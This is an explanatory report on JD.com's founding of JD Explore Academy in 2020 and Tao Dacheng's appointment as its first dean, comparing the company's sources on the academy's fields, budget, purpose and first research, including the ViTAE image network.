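# The founding of JD Explore Academy and the appointment of Tao Dacheng as its first dean

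## How JD.com launched the academy in November 2020

JD Explore Academy (京东探索研究院) is a research institute owned by the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The company announced it on 25 November 2020 at JD Discovery (JDD), its annual technology conference in Beijing, and presented the AI researcher Tao Dacheng as its first dean the following March. JD.com assigned the academy six research fields, including AI and quantum computing, and promised to recruit scientists from around the world. Some English-language reports call it the JD Exploration Research Institute.

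Most of the record of the founding comes from JD.com, much of it in short notices that employees wrote for the company's English-language blog. These notices are inconsistent on some basic points, including what the six fields were and when the academy began.

### A retailer with a technology strategy

JD.com began selling online in 2004, mainly electronics and home appliances. It listed on Nasdaq in 2014 and in Hong Kong in June 2020. In 2020 it had 472 million active customers and revenue of RMB 745.8 billion (US$114.3 billion), according to its annual report, filed in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2021). Sales of goods made up 87% of that revenue. The company employed 242,452 people in its warehouses and delivery network and 17,239 in research and development.

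*In-Depth Report* (Yang, 2021), a profile of JD.com's technology chief on the company blog, recounts that the founder, Richard Liu, told staff in early 2017 that the company would concentrate on three things for the next twelve years: "technology, technology and technology". Nine days before the academy's launch, in *JD.com Announces 2020 Third Quarter Results* (2020), the company described itself as a "technology driven e-commerce company" that was turning into a provider of technology and services built on its supply chain.

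The technology chief was Zhou Bowen. According to the curriculum vitae in Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, rising from research scientist to director at IBM Research and becoming chief scientist of the Watson Group, IBM's AI business. He joined JD.com in September 2017 as founding dean of JD AI Research, the company's AI laboratory. He was also president of the cloud and AI business and chair of JD.com's technology committee. According to Yang, the committee draws up the group's medium- and long-term technology plan and pools technical resources that the retail, logistics and finance units had kept to themselves. Yang says Zhou chaired it from his arrival in 2017, but that looks too early, since JD.com listed the committee's creation among the year's achievements in *Highlight Reel* (2019).

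JD AI Research and the academy were separate bodies. The laboratory worked only on AI, and its work was close to the company's products. In May 2021, for example, Cao (2021) reported in *JDT Representative on National TV* that the laboratory's deputy managing director, He Xiaodong, had explained on Chinese national television a customer-service chatbot that JD.com had supplied to the city of Datong. AI was one of the academy's six fields. In its Chinese sustainability report, *2018-2020年京东集团可持续发展报告*, JD.com described the academy as grounded in basic research (work meant to extend knowledge, not immediately to create a product) and devoted to frontier technology.

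It is unclear how the academy and the older laboratory, JD AI Research, were to divide AI research between them, and none of the launch notices explains it. JD Cloud Developers' *This Week's Top Tech News*, a condensed repost of a company newsletter, says the academy consolidates JD.com's research and development resources. JD AI Research still had its own name and management half a year later, so the consolidation was at most partial.

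### What JD.com spent on research in 2020

Yang says JD.com invested nearly RMB 18 billion in technology in 2020. The company's audited accounts, in the *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, show a research and development expense of RMB 16.1 billion (US$2.5 billion) for that year, roughly RMB 1.8 billion less.

Part of the explanation is that JD.com counts its research spending in two ways. Its accounts cover the listed company and the businesses it consolidates, which have not included JD Digits, the group's finance and technology affiliate, since June 2017. The company has used a wider count for publicity, as in *JD.com Ranks Among Top Five TMT Companies in China for R&D Investment*, which gave a total of RMB 17.9 billion for its listed and unlisted companies. But that total was for 2019, when the audited expense was RMB 14.6 billion.

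So Yang's figure is either a broader count for 2020 that happens to nearly match the previous year's or, as seems much more likely, the 2019 number with the wrong year. A true 2020 total of about RMB 18 billion would mean that research spending outside the listed company fell from about RMB 3.3 billion to less than 1.9 billion in a year, while spending inside it grew by 10.5%. Yang's other figures, more than 18,000 research and development employees at the end of 2020 and over 3,600 patent applications in five years, also look a year old. In December 2019, JD.com had already claimed 18,000 such employees in *Highlight Reel*, along with 3,651 patent applications in 2019 alone. Another company notice, *JD Cloud & AI Becomes One of the Big 4*, also lists a research staff of over 18,000 alongside the 2019 investment figure. The better numbers for 2020 are those in the accounts, which show research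 spending of RMB 16.1 billion and a research staff of 17,239 at the end of the year, up from 14,047 a year earlier.

Press coverage also mixes the two counts. China Daily's *JD to ramp up tech investment* (2019) reported more than RMB 13 billion of research spending in the first three quarters of 2019. On the audited count, that would leave at most RMB 1.6 billion for the final quarter, which is hard to believe, so the newspaper had probably received the wider figure. It compared this with the audited figure of RMB 12.1 billion for the whole of 2018. JD.com seems to have made the same mismatched comparison when it advertised growth of 47.8% for 2019, because RMB 17.9 billion is 47.8% more than RMB 12.1 billion. On the audited figures, growth that year was 20.4%.

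Neither count measures the kind of research the academy was set up to do. JD.com's research and development expense consists mainly of pay for the people who design, build and run its technology platform, plus servers, bandwidth, data centres, rent and utilities. The expense fell from 2.6% of revenue in 2018 to 2.2% in 2020 because sales grew faster. None of the launch reports gives a budget for the academy, so it is unclear what share of the RMB 16.1 billion, if any, JD.com meant for it.

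### The announcement at JDD

The 2020 conference was the fourth JDD and focused mainly on the supply chain. In his keynote, Jon Liao, the chief strategy officer, set out three aims for the next ten years: to strengthen the real economy, make industries more efficient and promote environmentally friendly programmes. Zhou predicted that every company in the world would be a technology company by 2030. He then joined other executives on stage to unveil the academy, Cao and Kidron (2020) reported in *JDD Series* on the company blog the next day.

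JD.com launched four products for business and government customers at the same event:

- a retail cloud service, which opens JD.com's own retail technology and data to other companies
- a digital supply chain platform, which JD.com credited with cutting the logistics costs of the consumer-goods company Amway by 10% and its inventory turnover from 75 days to 45
- a platform for automated customer service, which had served customers 320 million times during that month's Singles' Day sale
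- a city management system, on which the city of Nantong had built a command centre

JD.com presented the products with named customers and results, but for the academy it offered only a list of fields and a promise to recruit, and announced no dean, budget or first project. The academy also got little attention in the company's English publicity over the following days. *Photo Gallery* (2020), JD.com's summary of the week, covers the conference and the four products but not the academy. *JD's Tech Chair Receives Top AI Award* (Cao, 2020), a notice about Zhou from 7 December, repeats his prediction for 2030 but also leaves the academy out. These omissions are limited evidence, since the blog addressed readers abroad and Chinese state media did cover the launch. Still, the evidence suggests that JDD was mainly a sales event and that the academy was a small part of it.

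### The six fields

JD.com and the press agreed that the academy had six fields, but their lists differed. The table gives the lists published in Synced's *JD.com Set Up JD Exploration Research Institute to Further Research* (a news item dated the day of the launch), by China Banking News, and by Yang six months later.

| Item | Synced | China Banking News | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | yes | yes | yes |
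| Quantum computing | yes | yes | yes |
| Data science | yes | yes | yes |
| Decentralised computing | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineering and management | yes | no | yes |
| Ethics | on its own | on its own | paired with science |
| Science and art | yes | yes | no mention of art |
| Items in the list | seven | six | six |

Synced's headline mentions six areas, but its text lists seven. JD.com's English announcement of the launch lists the same seven in the same order, except that it specifies "scientific research ethics". By March 2021, when the company announced Tao's appointment, it had switched to the list of six that Yang repeats.

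The seven items can be read as six fields in two ways. One is to treat "data science, engineering and management" as a single field whose commas misled English readers. That fits the word order at the launch and would explain the list in China Banking News, where "data sciences" could be short for the whole phrase. The other is to group ethics with science and art, roughly as JD.com did in 2021, though by then it no longer included art. The first reading fits the 2020 reports better, while the second is closer to the company's later usage. A Chinese original of the list would probably settle the question, but none has been found, and JD.com's Chinese sustainability report records the founding without naming the fields.

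The differences between the lists are small for most purposes. Every list includes AI, quantum computing (which uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to calculate), data science, and decentralised computing (which spreads work over many machines with no central controller). The lists differ on engineering and management, ethics, and science and art, which are also the areas where it is hardest to see what an online retailer intended.

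### The hiring target

JD.com wanted at least three leading international scientists in each field within three years, according to Synced and China Banking News. The company's English notices of the launch mention only a plan to recruit global talent, without a number.

A minimum of three scientists in each of six fields comes to 18 people, assuming nobody counts towards two fields. Three years from the launch ends in November 2023. Synced listed seven items, which would give a minimum of 21 if each were a separate field, but JD.com spoke of six fields, so 18 is the better reading.

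Eighteen people would be about one in a thousand of JD.com's research and development staff at the end of 2020, but as a target for senior recruitment it was more demanding than that share suggests. Zhou told Yang in 2021 that six Fellows of the IEEE, an international engineering society, had joined JD.com's technology teams since he arrived in late 2017. Fellow is the society's highest grade of membership, though a leading scholar of ethics or art would be unlikely to hold it. If the fellowship is a fair stand-in for "leading international scientist", the academy would have had to find three times as many such people in three years as the whole company had found in about three and a half. Neither news report includes JD.com's criteria for deciding who qualified, which leaves much room for interpretation in judging whether it met the target.

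### The founding date

Nearly all the sources indicate that JD.com founded the academy in November 2020, although the company's March 2021 announcement of Tao's appointment described it as established "earlier this year". Cao and Kidron described the unveiling on 26 November, the day after it happened, and Synced and China Banking News date it to the 25th. JD.com's later publications agree. Yang writes that Zhou announced the academy "last November", and the timeline in *2018-2020年京东集团可持续发展报告* lists it among the events of November and December 2020, using a verb that means "established" and not just "announced".

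The phrase from March 2021 may be a slip, or it could refer to a later step, such as the academy's registration or the arrival of its first staff, though JD.com mentioned no such step. The announcement is securely dated to 25 November 2020, which is also the best available date for the founding. That date does not establish when research began there, and JD.com did not name someone to lead the academy until four months later.

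## Tao Dacheng's appointment in March 2021

JD.com made Tao's appointment public by 12 March 2021, about fifteen weeks after it launched the academy. Synced and China Banking News reported the launch without naming a dean, and no evidence was found that Tao attended. The first dated mention of him as head of the academy is in the company blog's *Photo Gallery* for 8 to 12 March. JD.com also published a longer notice with a short quotation from Tao.

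The gallery covers a single working week, so the longer notice probably came out between that Monday and Friday. No source found gives the exact day, or the day Tao started work. In both texts JD.com wrote that he "has been appointed", which does not show when it made the decision.

### Tao's career before JD.com

Tao grew up in north-west China, the son of an engineer, according to *Ambassador for AI*, a China Daily profile by Wilson (2017). His staff page at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), *陶大程*, lists a first degree from USTC in Hefei, a master's from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a doctorate from the University of London.

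Tao spent most of his career as a professor in Australia. He became a professor at the University of Technology Sydney in 2010 and won a fellowship from the Australian Research Council in 2013, according to Academia Europaea's *Dacheng Tao*. He also directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, according to a speaker's biography in *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017). Wilson writes that Tao moved to the University of Sydney in 2016.

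In 2017 he won an Australian Laureate Fellowship, one of the research council's awards for senior researchers, to develop software that can interpret video from moving cameras, according to the University of Sydney's *AI expert awarded one of America's highest science honours* (2017). This is harder than with a fixed camera because everything in the picture shifts, and the software has to separate the camera's movement from that of the objects. Tao said in the university's *Academic recognised for excellence in data mining* (2019) that the project had already helped to explain why deep learning, which passes data through many layers of calculation, outperforms shallower methods, and had produced a way to estimate distances from a single colour image.

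The university also made him the first director of the UBTECH Sydney Artificial Intelligence Centre in 2017. It set up the $7.5 million centre in partnership with UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, according to CIO Australia's *University of Sydney launches research centre to explore AI*. UBTECH is based in Shenzhen, so Tao had already led a research centre linked to a Chinese technology company. He said the partnership would help put university research to practical use.

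JD.com gave no reason for choosing Tao beyond his academic standing, and most of its notice lists his honours. His experience of running research centres and his ties to China presumably helped. His expertise did not cover all six of the academy's fields. USTC lists 50 of his papers, nearly all on computer vision (software that interprets images and video) or other kinds of machine learning, and none has quantum computing, decentralised computing or ethics in its title. Tao had expertise in AI and data science, but the academy would have needed other people for much of the rest.

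### The McCluskey award and representation learning

Shortly before the appointment, Tao won the IEEE Computer Society's 2021 Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award, which honours innovative work in computing over the previous decade. JD.com quoted the citation as "for exceptional contributions to representation learning and its applications" and said he was the only Chinese scientist to win the award that year.

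A representation, in this sense, is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of data. A computer receives a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as three million numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. These numbers are a poor basis for deciding whether the photograph shows a shoe, because most of them can change if the photographer moves slightly.

Representation learning replaces the three million numbers with a much shorter list, perhaps a few hundred, in which pictures of similar things get similar numbers. In symbols, a function f turns an input x of D numbers into z = f(x), a list of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than D. A second, often simpler program then uses z to sort or group the pictures. Engineers once designed such functions by hand, but in representation learning a program learns f by adjusting it repeatedly until z serves its purpose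 well on a large set of examples.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Dacheng Tao* credits Tao with methods for finding representations that are "succinct, robust, and effective". A succinct representation uses few numbers, a robust one changes little when the data are noisy, and an effective one keeps what the task requires. These aims conflict somewhat, since using fewer numbers discards more of the original data and may lose a detail the task requires.

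One of Tao's older methods, GoDec, shows how this can work. He published it with Tianyi Zhou in 2011, and USTC lists a prize for the paper in 2020. GoDec splits a large table of numbers, X, into three parts:

X = L + S + G

L is "low-rank", meaning that each of its columns is a mix of the same few patterns. S is "sparse", meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, and G is leftover noise. Suppose each column of X holds one frame of a video from a fixed security camera. The background hardly changes, so it ends up in L, and people walking past end up in S. The user limits the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S, and the method searches for the L and S that leave the least in G.

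Tao also worked on multi-view learning, which combines data from several sources. For example, a robot may have several sensors that record the same scene in different forms, and the aim is to learn one representation from all of them. The Australian Academy of Science lists face recognition, autonomous driving, web image search and activity analysis among the practical uses of his algorithms. Image search is clearly useful to an online shop, but JD.com did not mention this in its notice.

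### The publication counts

JD.com credited Tao with more than 500 papers "in top international conferences and journals" and nearly 60,000 citations. The citation figure is plausible. The University of Sydney reported over 36,000 in February 2019, and *Professor Dacheng Tao*, a biography from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), gave more than 48,000 in April 2020. At that rate of growth, he would have had close to 60,000 by March 2021.

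JD.com's claim that Tao had published over 500 papers in leading venues is more doubtful. The University of Sydney also counted over 500 papers, but did not claim that they had all appeared in leading venues. ACOLA counted more than 300 in leading journals and conferences, and USTC, using a similar description, counted "over 200". JD.com seems to have mistaken his total number of papers for the number in leading venues. Even 200 such papers would make him a very productive researcher, so the error, if it is one, makes little difference to the case for hiring him.

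### What happened to his post in Sydney

It is broadly accurate to say that JD.com recruited Tao from the University of Sydney, though the company's notice doesn't mention the university. The biographies suggest that he did not simply leave one job for the other in March 2021.

In April 2020 ACOLA described Tao as a professor of computer science at Sydney, a Laureate Fellow and director of the UBTECH centre. The USTC page, whose web address contains the date 22 January 2021, lists none of those posts and does not mention JD.com. It describes him as an adviser and chief scientist at Sydney's Digital Science Institute, and as a chair professor at USTC on the "visiting track".

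The date in a web address shows when someone created a page, not when they last edited it, but this page's text fits the date. The latest awards it lists are from November 2020, and the McCluskey award is missing. Several papers for conferences in December 2020 and February 2021 have asterisks instead of page numbers, which suggests the proceedings were not yet out. Tao or USTC therefore probably wrote the text around the turn of the year.

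If so, Tao had stopped presenting himself as a full-time Sydney professor some weeks before JD.com announced his appointment. This is the only sign found that the company may have recruited him earlier. The page lists an advisory role and a visiting chair, which usually accompany a main job, but it lists no main job. He may have agreed to join JD.com and been unable to say so yet, but he may also have been between posts or have left his professorship off a page written for USTC. One of the November 2020 awards was the University of Sydney's own prize for outstanding research, so he still had a close connection with the university in the month the academy launched.

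Tao kept the advisory role after he joined JD.com. His entry at The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), which elected him in 2022, lists the role beside his JD.com posts. The entry also gives his affiliation as the University of Sydney and his country of residence as Australia, and it calls the Sydney body the "Digital Sciences Initiative" rather than an institute.

*SkipNode*, a paper on neural networks first posted in December 2021, complicates this account. Its biography of Tao describes him as "currently" a professor and Laureate Fellow at Sydney and does not mention JD.com. The biography dates from 2022 or later, since it includes his TWAS fellowship and a degree that a co-author received in 2022. It may be an old text with a few additions, or Tao may have returned to Sydney later or kept his professorship throughout. Laureate Fellowships normally last five years, so one awarded in 2017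 would still have been running in March 2021. No source found explains what happened to it.

Most likely, Tao's main job moved from Sydney to JD.com between late 2020 and March 2021, and he stayed on at the university in a smaller role. The evidence for the smaller role is weaker than the number of biographies suggests. Several of them share whole sentences, one of which had already appeared in the 2017 workshop proceedings, so they probably all derive from a text that Tao supplied. No statement from the University of Sydney about the terms of the arrangement has turned up.

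### His titles at JD.com

Sources also translate Tao's Chinese title, 院长, in different ways: it can mean "dean", "director" or "president". JD.com's English notices call him "director" of the academy. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Network Towards Multiview Representation Learning for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, first posted in January 2022, uses "president" in its author biography. TWAS uses "Inaugural Director", as do two undated pages: Tsinghua University's *Dacheng Tao*, which lists him as a visiting professor, and a speaker's biography from HKIAS, an institute at City University of Hong Kong. The different translations do not indicate a change of post, and "inaugural" supports the view that the academy had no dean before him.

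His rank in the company is a separate matter, because a vice president and a senior vice president are on different levels.

| Source | Date | Post at the academy | Rank at JD.com | Role at Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Photo Gallery* | 12 March 2021 | Director | none given | none given |
| Tsinghua University | undated, 2021 or later | Inaugural Director | Vice President | adviser |
| *Knowledge Graph Augmented Network Towards Multiview Representation Learning for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* | first posted January 2022 | President | Senior Vice President | adviser and chief scientist |
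| TWAS | elected 2022 | Inaugural Director | Senior Vice President | adviser and chief scientist |
| HKIAS | undated, 2022 or later | Inaugural Director | Senior Vice President | adviser and chief scientist |

JD.com did not mention a corporate rank for Tao when it announced his appointment, although it had given one for another prominent computer scientist about a week earlier. On 4 March, Wang (2021) announced on the company blog, in *IEEE & ACM Fellow Dr. He Tian Joins JD Logistics*, that He Tian was joining "as vice president" to run AI and data science for the logistics business. Tao may have received his rank later, or the writer of his notice may have left it out.

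Only the Tsinghua biography calls Tao a vice president. It lists fewer honours than the HKIAS page and may well be older. If so, Tao joined as a vice president, or became one soon afterwards, and was later promoted. But the title on the Tsinghua page could also be a mistake. "Senior vice president" is the better-supported title for 2022, and his rank in March 2021 is unknown.

### Why he moved

Tao's only known comment at the time is quoted in JD.com's notice. He called the company "very ambitious" and said he was excited to join, but did not explain why he was leaving a university post.

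JD.com did publish such an explanation from He Tian, the scientist it had hired for the logistics business. In *Head of JDL AI* (Dawson, 2021), an interview published on the company blog on 1 April, He said his academic ideas "didn't necessarily create value in the practical real world" and that this had changed at JD.com. No comparable interview with Tao has turned up, and Tao's reasons can't be inferred from He Tian's, since He went to run the technology of an operating business and Tao went to lead a research institute.

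Tao's earlier remarks about his career point, if anything, the other way. He told Wilson in 2017 that he could have gone into the commercial world, but that university suited him because it gave him the freedom to do research and teach. In the same interview he said that Australia needed more funding to support research and keep its young graduates, and that China was doing very well at attracting talent from overseas. He was talking about Australian science in general, three and a half years before he joined JD.com, so it would be a stretch to treat those remarks as an account of his own decision.

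## What JD.com, Tao and the press said the academy was for

In a short statement about joining JD.com, Tao said the company was developing advanced technologies "for transforming the digital industry", and that he hoped to carry out its mission "to explore new fundamental technologies". The first aim is commercial, while the second sounds like basic research. The statement is better evidence of what he thought the academy was for than of why he moved.

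JD.com's own descriptions also mix the two aims, sometimes within a sentence, so they support seeing the academy both as a basic-research institute and as an arm of the business. JD.com may also have wanted the academy mainly to attract scientists and improve its reputation. This is an inference from the company's management and publicity, not a claim made by a named critic.

### A basic-research institute

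In its notice of Tao's appointment, JD.com wrote that the academy would try to "realize disruptive technologies from the basic theoretical level". This seems to mean developing technologies that displace existing ones by starting from theoretical questions, such as why deep learning works. Yang used almost the same words two months later, and JD.com's Chinese sustainability report also described the academy as grounded in basic research. The choice of fields fits this account, since quantum computing had no practical use in retail in 2020.

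According to Yang, Zhou believed a retailer should pay for such work because being at the frontier of information technology was the only certain way for a company to thrive over the next ten years.

China Banking News reported that Chinese state media had presented the academy as an attempt to emulate Bell Labs, Google X and Amazon's Grand Challenge laboratory. It did not name the state outlet, and the original report has not been found. The comparison does not appear in JD.com's English notices either, so it is unclear whether it came from the company or a journalist. The three laboratories worked in quite different ways.

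Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. The steady income from that monopoly let the laboratory wait years for results. Its scientists made the first transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. They had unusual freedom to study the physics of materials, but AT&T also wanted to replace the fragile vacuum tubes in its network. The comparison therefore implies secure funding and time for long-term research that still served the parent company's needs. JD.com had no such monopoly, and it spent a total of 2.2% of its revenue on research and development.

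The comparison with Google X implies patience, but less interest in theory. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, paid for it largely with advertising revenue, and made Waymo a separate company in 2016. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix only in October 2020, the month before JD.com launched the academy. The project was independent of Google's existing products, but it was meant to create a new one.

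The comparison with Amazon's Grand Challenge is harder to interpret because Amazon has published little about the laboratory, which China Banking News described as working on medical breakthroughs. The comparison presumably rests on both companies being online retailers that fund research outside retail. It gives little indication of how much money JD.com would spend or for how long.

Of the three, only Bell Labs is well known for basic research. The state-media comparison is therefore better evidence that someone expected ambitious, long-term work than that they expected theoretical work with no product in mind.

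### An arm of the business

JD.com began its notice of Tao's appointment by writing that he would lead the team in exploring AI applications that "might drive JD.com's business in the future", and mentioned basic theory only at the end. The company's photo gallery for the same week, *This Week at JD* (2021), repeats the business aim in nearly the same sentence but leaves out "might" and the theory. The missing "might" probably reflects hasty editing.

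Even the sentence that mentions the "basic theoretical level" ends with a practical aim, "in order to better serve the development of the real economy". The "real economy" is a common term in Chinese government policy for the production and sale of goods and services, as distinct from finance. At the launch, JD Cloud Developers stated the practical aim more directly, describing a technology hub that would help industries digitalise and speed up the application of research.

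The plan for the academy was several months old by then. In a profile of Zhou published earlier in 2020, Wang reported that Zhou would set up "an exploration research institute" where scientists from around the world could work with JD.com on "academic and commercial collaborations". The institute was part of a scheme Zhou called ABCDE, for AI, big data, cloud, devices and exploration. He described exploration as staying curious, trying new practices and "pushing the edge" of the other four, which were already part of JD.com's technology business.

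Explaining why he had returned to China to work on AI, Zhou also told Wang that "we must carry out our research based on real operations and real scenarios". That would be an odd rule for an institute devoted to theory, but given the context, he may not have meant it to cover everything the company did.

An undated, unsigned Chinese description combines both accounts. It appears on a web page that hosts *京东探索研究院院长陶大程:深度学习的基础与可信AI* (2021), a notice from the newsletter 图与推荐 about an online lecture by Tao that September. It describes the academy as a research and development department that builds on the technical work of JD.com's business units. It says the academy's goals include disruptive innovation "from the level of basic theory" and original technology for the company's retail, logistics, health and technology operations.

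Later events fit the business account somewhat better. TMTPost's *Alibaba and JD.com Double Down on AI* reported in September 2025 that Richard Liu, JD.com's founder, had become the institute's president. But this is weak evidence of what the company intended five years earlier.

A company can pay for basic research and still expect to profit from it eventually, as AT&T did. The practical questions are who chose the academy's problems and whether a promising project could continue if JD.com had no use for it. None of the statements from the launch or the appointment covers either point.

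### A way to recruit scientists and build a reputation

Zhou's duties are the first reason to believe this account. According to Wang, JD.com had made him responsible for building its technology brand and its talent team, and he planned and announced the academy. In March 2020, in *JD Cloud & AI Becomes One of the Big 4*, the company described the technology committee he chaired as a centre for talent management and "an engine to increase JD's influence in the broader technology community". An institute with a broad scientific mission would have helped him with both tasks, particularly in recruiting professors who did not want to join a product team.

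JD.com also emphasized recruitment when it wrote about the academy. *JD Unveils Four New Enterprise Level Products* (2020), the company's English report of the launch, has two sentences on the academy, one of which is about hiring. In March 2021 the company presented Tao's arrival as part of its effort to recruit "top talent from all over the world".

JD.com valued academic honours as publicity. Zhou, for example, counted the IEEE Fellows who had joined the company, and the company blog ran an "IEEE Fellows Series" that included *Using AI to Break down Communication Barriers* (Kidron, 2021), a profile of He Xiaodong of JD AI Research. When He Tian joined the logistics business, Wang's headline put He Tian's two fellowships before his name.

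But these examples also weaken the account. Zhou was counting Fellows across all of JD.com's technology teams, and neither He Xiaodong nor He Tian was hired for the academy. The company could evidently recruit and publicize distinguished scientists without a new institute. The sparse English publicity for the launch also counts against the account, though less strongly.

Zhou's explanation of why people came is closer to the business account. He told Yang that specialists found JD.com's "rich business scenarios very attractive", meaning the chance to develop technology on the company's own operations. JD.com very likely founded the academy partly for recruitment and reputation, but there is little evidence that these were its main reasons.

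### What the press reported

Almost all the coverage found for this report repeats information from JD.com. Synced, the English-language sister publication of the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, ran one paragraph on the launch. It listed the fields and the hiring target, then added company-wide research figures that JD.com had released in January 2020. It included no interview and no comment from an outside scientist. China Banking News gave much the same facts, adding only the comparison from state media.

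The only accounts of Tao's appointment found in English or Chinese are on JD.com's own blog. The Chinese record is particularly incomplete. Searches for phrases announcing the academy's founding or Tao's appointment, and for coverage by 机器之心, found no original article, but other technology outlets such as 量子位, 雷锋网, 36氪 and 新智元 may well have covered them. The lack of results doesn't show that the Chinese technology press ignored the academy or that it accepted the company's description.

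The coverage also lacks a budget. JD.com's larger rival Alibaba had announced a figure for its own research academy three years earlier. *Alibaba Aims to “Master the Laws” of AI* (Sun, 2017) reported that Alibaba planned to invest more than $15 billion over three years in emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing. That averages $5 billion a year, about twice JD.com's whole research and development expense for 2020. Such a pledge may include spending that the company would have made anyway, but it gives outsiders a figure to check. The only comparable number for JD.com's academy is the hiring target, and neither the company nor the press gave a headcount.

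Tao probably reported to Zhou, who had planned the academy, but no source found confirms this. The World Economic Forum's *Zhou Bowen*, an undated biography, lists Zhou as head of a "JD Technology Exploration Lab". The lab could be a separate body, or this could be an early name for the academy, in which case Zhou ran it before Tao.

In a reorganisation on 31 March 2021, JD.com merged JD Digits with its cloud and AI businesses, and Zhou took charge of a new "Foundational Technology Division". Yang wrote that the division would work on AI, big data, blockchain and security and was not looking for short-term returns. The academy was evidently not the only part of JD.com with a stated long-term aim. The division's work could easily have overlapped with the academy's, and Yang did not explain how the two were related.

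### Three questions that separate the accounts

The subjects of the academy's papers are better evidence of whether it did basic research than the number of papers. A basic-research institute should have produced theory with no obvious use to a retailer, while a business arm would have taken more of its problems from shopping, logistics and customer service. An institute founded for prestige could have done either, provided that leading conferences accepted the results. Zhou's teams at JD.com had already published more than 130 papers in leading AI venues by 2020, according to Wang, while working close to the company's products, so a high count would not show that the academy did basic research.

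The fields of the academy's senior scientists could indicate its purpose. A basic-research institute with six fields would need specialists in each, a business arm could concentrate on AI, and a company hiring for prestige would want famous people from any field. The Chinese description hosted with the notice from 图与推荐 lists only three areas, all of which it classes as AI in a broad sense: quantum machine learning, trustworthy AI and "super deep learning". JD.com may therefore have narrowed the academy's scope at some point, but the description is undated, so it does not show when.

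JD.com's wording for the ethics field varied from list to list. A company text summarised in BestHub's *JD.com’s Vision for AI-Driven Integration of Technology and the Real Economy* calls it "technology ethics and philosophy". The versions could be different translations of one Chinese phrase, but they suggest rather different kinds of work.

Zhou was interested in trustworthy AI before the academy was founded. In January 2020, *Trustworthy AI* (Zhou, 2020) described growing concern about AI among academics, business leaders and policy makers. The term refers to AI that is reliable, explainable, fair, protective of privacy and accountable, though definitions vary. Zhou had proposed six principles for it in 2019. Yang reports that Zhou regarded fairness, accountability and value alignment as matters of social responsibility, and robustness, reproducibility and explainability as technical challenges.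 Zhou also had a commercial reason to care about trust, telling Yang, "that's how AI can continue to expand and grow".

Computer scientists could work on the technical principles without any ethicists on the staff. If JD.com meant this work by "ethics", papers on robustness or explainability would be good evidence of a programme. If it meant studying how the company ought to use AI, the evidence would need to be something like the appointment of ethicists or published reviews of JD.com's own products.

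## What the academy researched and whom it hired by the end of 2021

The earliest research found from the academy dates from June 2021, three months after JD.com announced Tao's appointment. *ViTAE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described a neural network that recognises images, and *Accelerating variational quantum algorithms with multiple quantum processors* (Du, Qian and Tao, 2021) proposed a way to train quantum programs on several machines at once. In July, the academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

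The table compares this work with the six fields JD.com listed in *Top AI Scholar Heads JD Explore Academy*, its notice of Tao's appointment.

| Field | People found at the academy by the end of 2021 | First papers or projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Tao Dacheng; interns Yufei Xu and Qiming Zhang | image recognition, Xu and colleagues, June 2021 |
| Quantum computing | Yuxuan Du; intern Yang Qian | distributed training, Du and colleagues, June 2021 |
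| Data science | none found, apart from Tao | none found |
| Decentralised computing | none found | none found |
| Engineering and management | none found | none found |
| Ethics and science | none found | white paper, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, July 2021 |

The academy's staff very probably wrote other papers that year, so "none found" does not mean none existed. But JD.com's own selection looks much the same. JD Tech's summary of the year, *JD.com Announces 2021 Technology Achievements*, lists the white paper, the image network, the quantum method and a language model as the company's main AI results. It also reports more than 220 papers at leading conferences from the whole company, not just the academy.

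### The image-recognition network

ViTAE is a vision transformer. A network of this type cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers known as a token, and lets every token draw on all the others. It first computes three versions of the tokens, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to every other. Dividing by √D, where D is the length of a token, keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each token then becomes a weighted average of the values.

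This method is good at connecting distant parts of a picture, but the network has to learn basic things from examples, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together and that a bird is still a bird when it fills more of the frame. Vision transformers therefore tend to need more pictures and longer training than convolutional networks, an older type that slides small filters across the picture and has these assumptions built in.

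Xu and colleagues put convolutions back into the transformer in two places. Three "reduction cells" shrink the image by factors of four, two and two, turning 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. Each cell applies several filters at once, some sampling pixels close together and others sampling pixels further apart, so a single token holds both fine detail and its wider surroundings. A stack of "normal cells" follows, 7 in the small version and 14 in the larger one. In these cells, attention and convolution process the same tokens in parallel, and the network adds their results. Earlier hybrids had mostly run the two in sequence, which the team thought lost some of the wider context.

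They tested the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The accuracy below is the share of test photographs for which the network's top prediction was correct.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 11.7 | 70.3% |
| T2T-ViT-7 | transformer | 4.3 | 71.7% |
| ViTAE, small | hybrid | 4.8 | 75.3% |
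| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 60.2 | 78.9% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer | 21.5 | 81.5% |
| CeiT-S | hybrid | 24.2 | 82.0% |
| ViTAE, larger | hybrid | 23.6 | 82.0% |

The small version beat T2T-ViT-7, the transformer it built on, by 3.6 percentage points. The larger version beat its matching transformer by only half a point, and a rival hybrid did equally well. These results are roughly consistent with the idea that built-in assumptions matter most when a network has little capacity to learn them.

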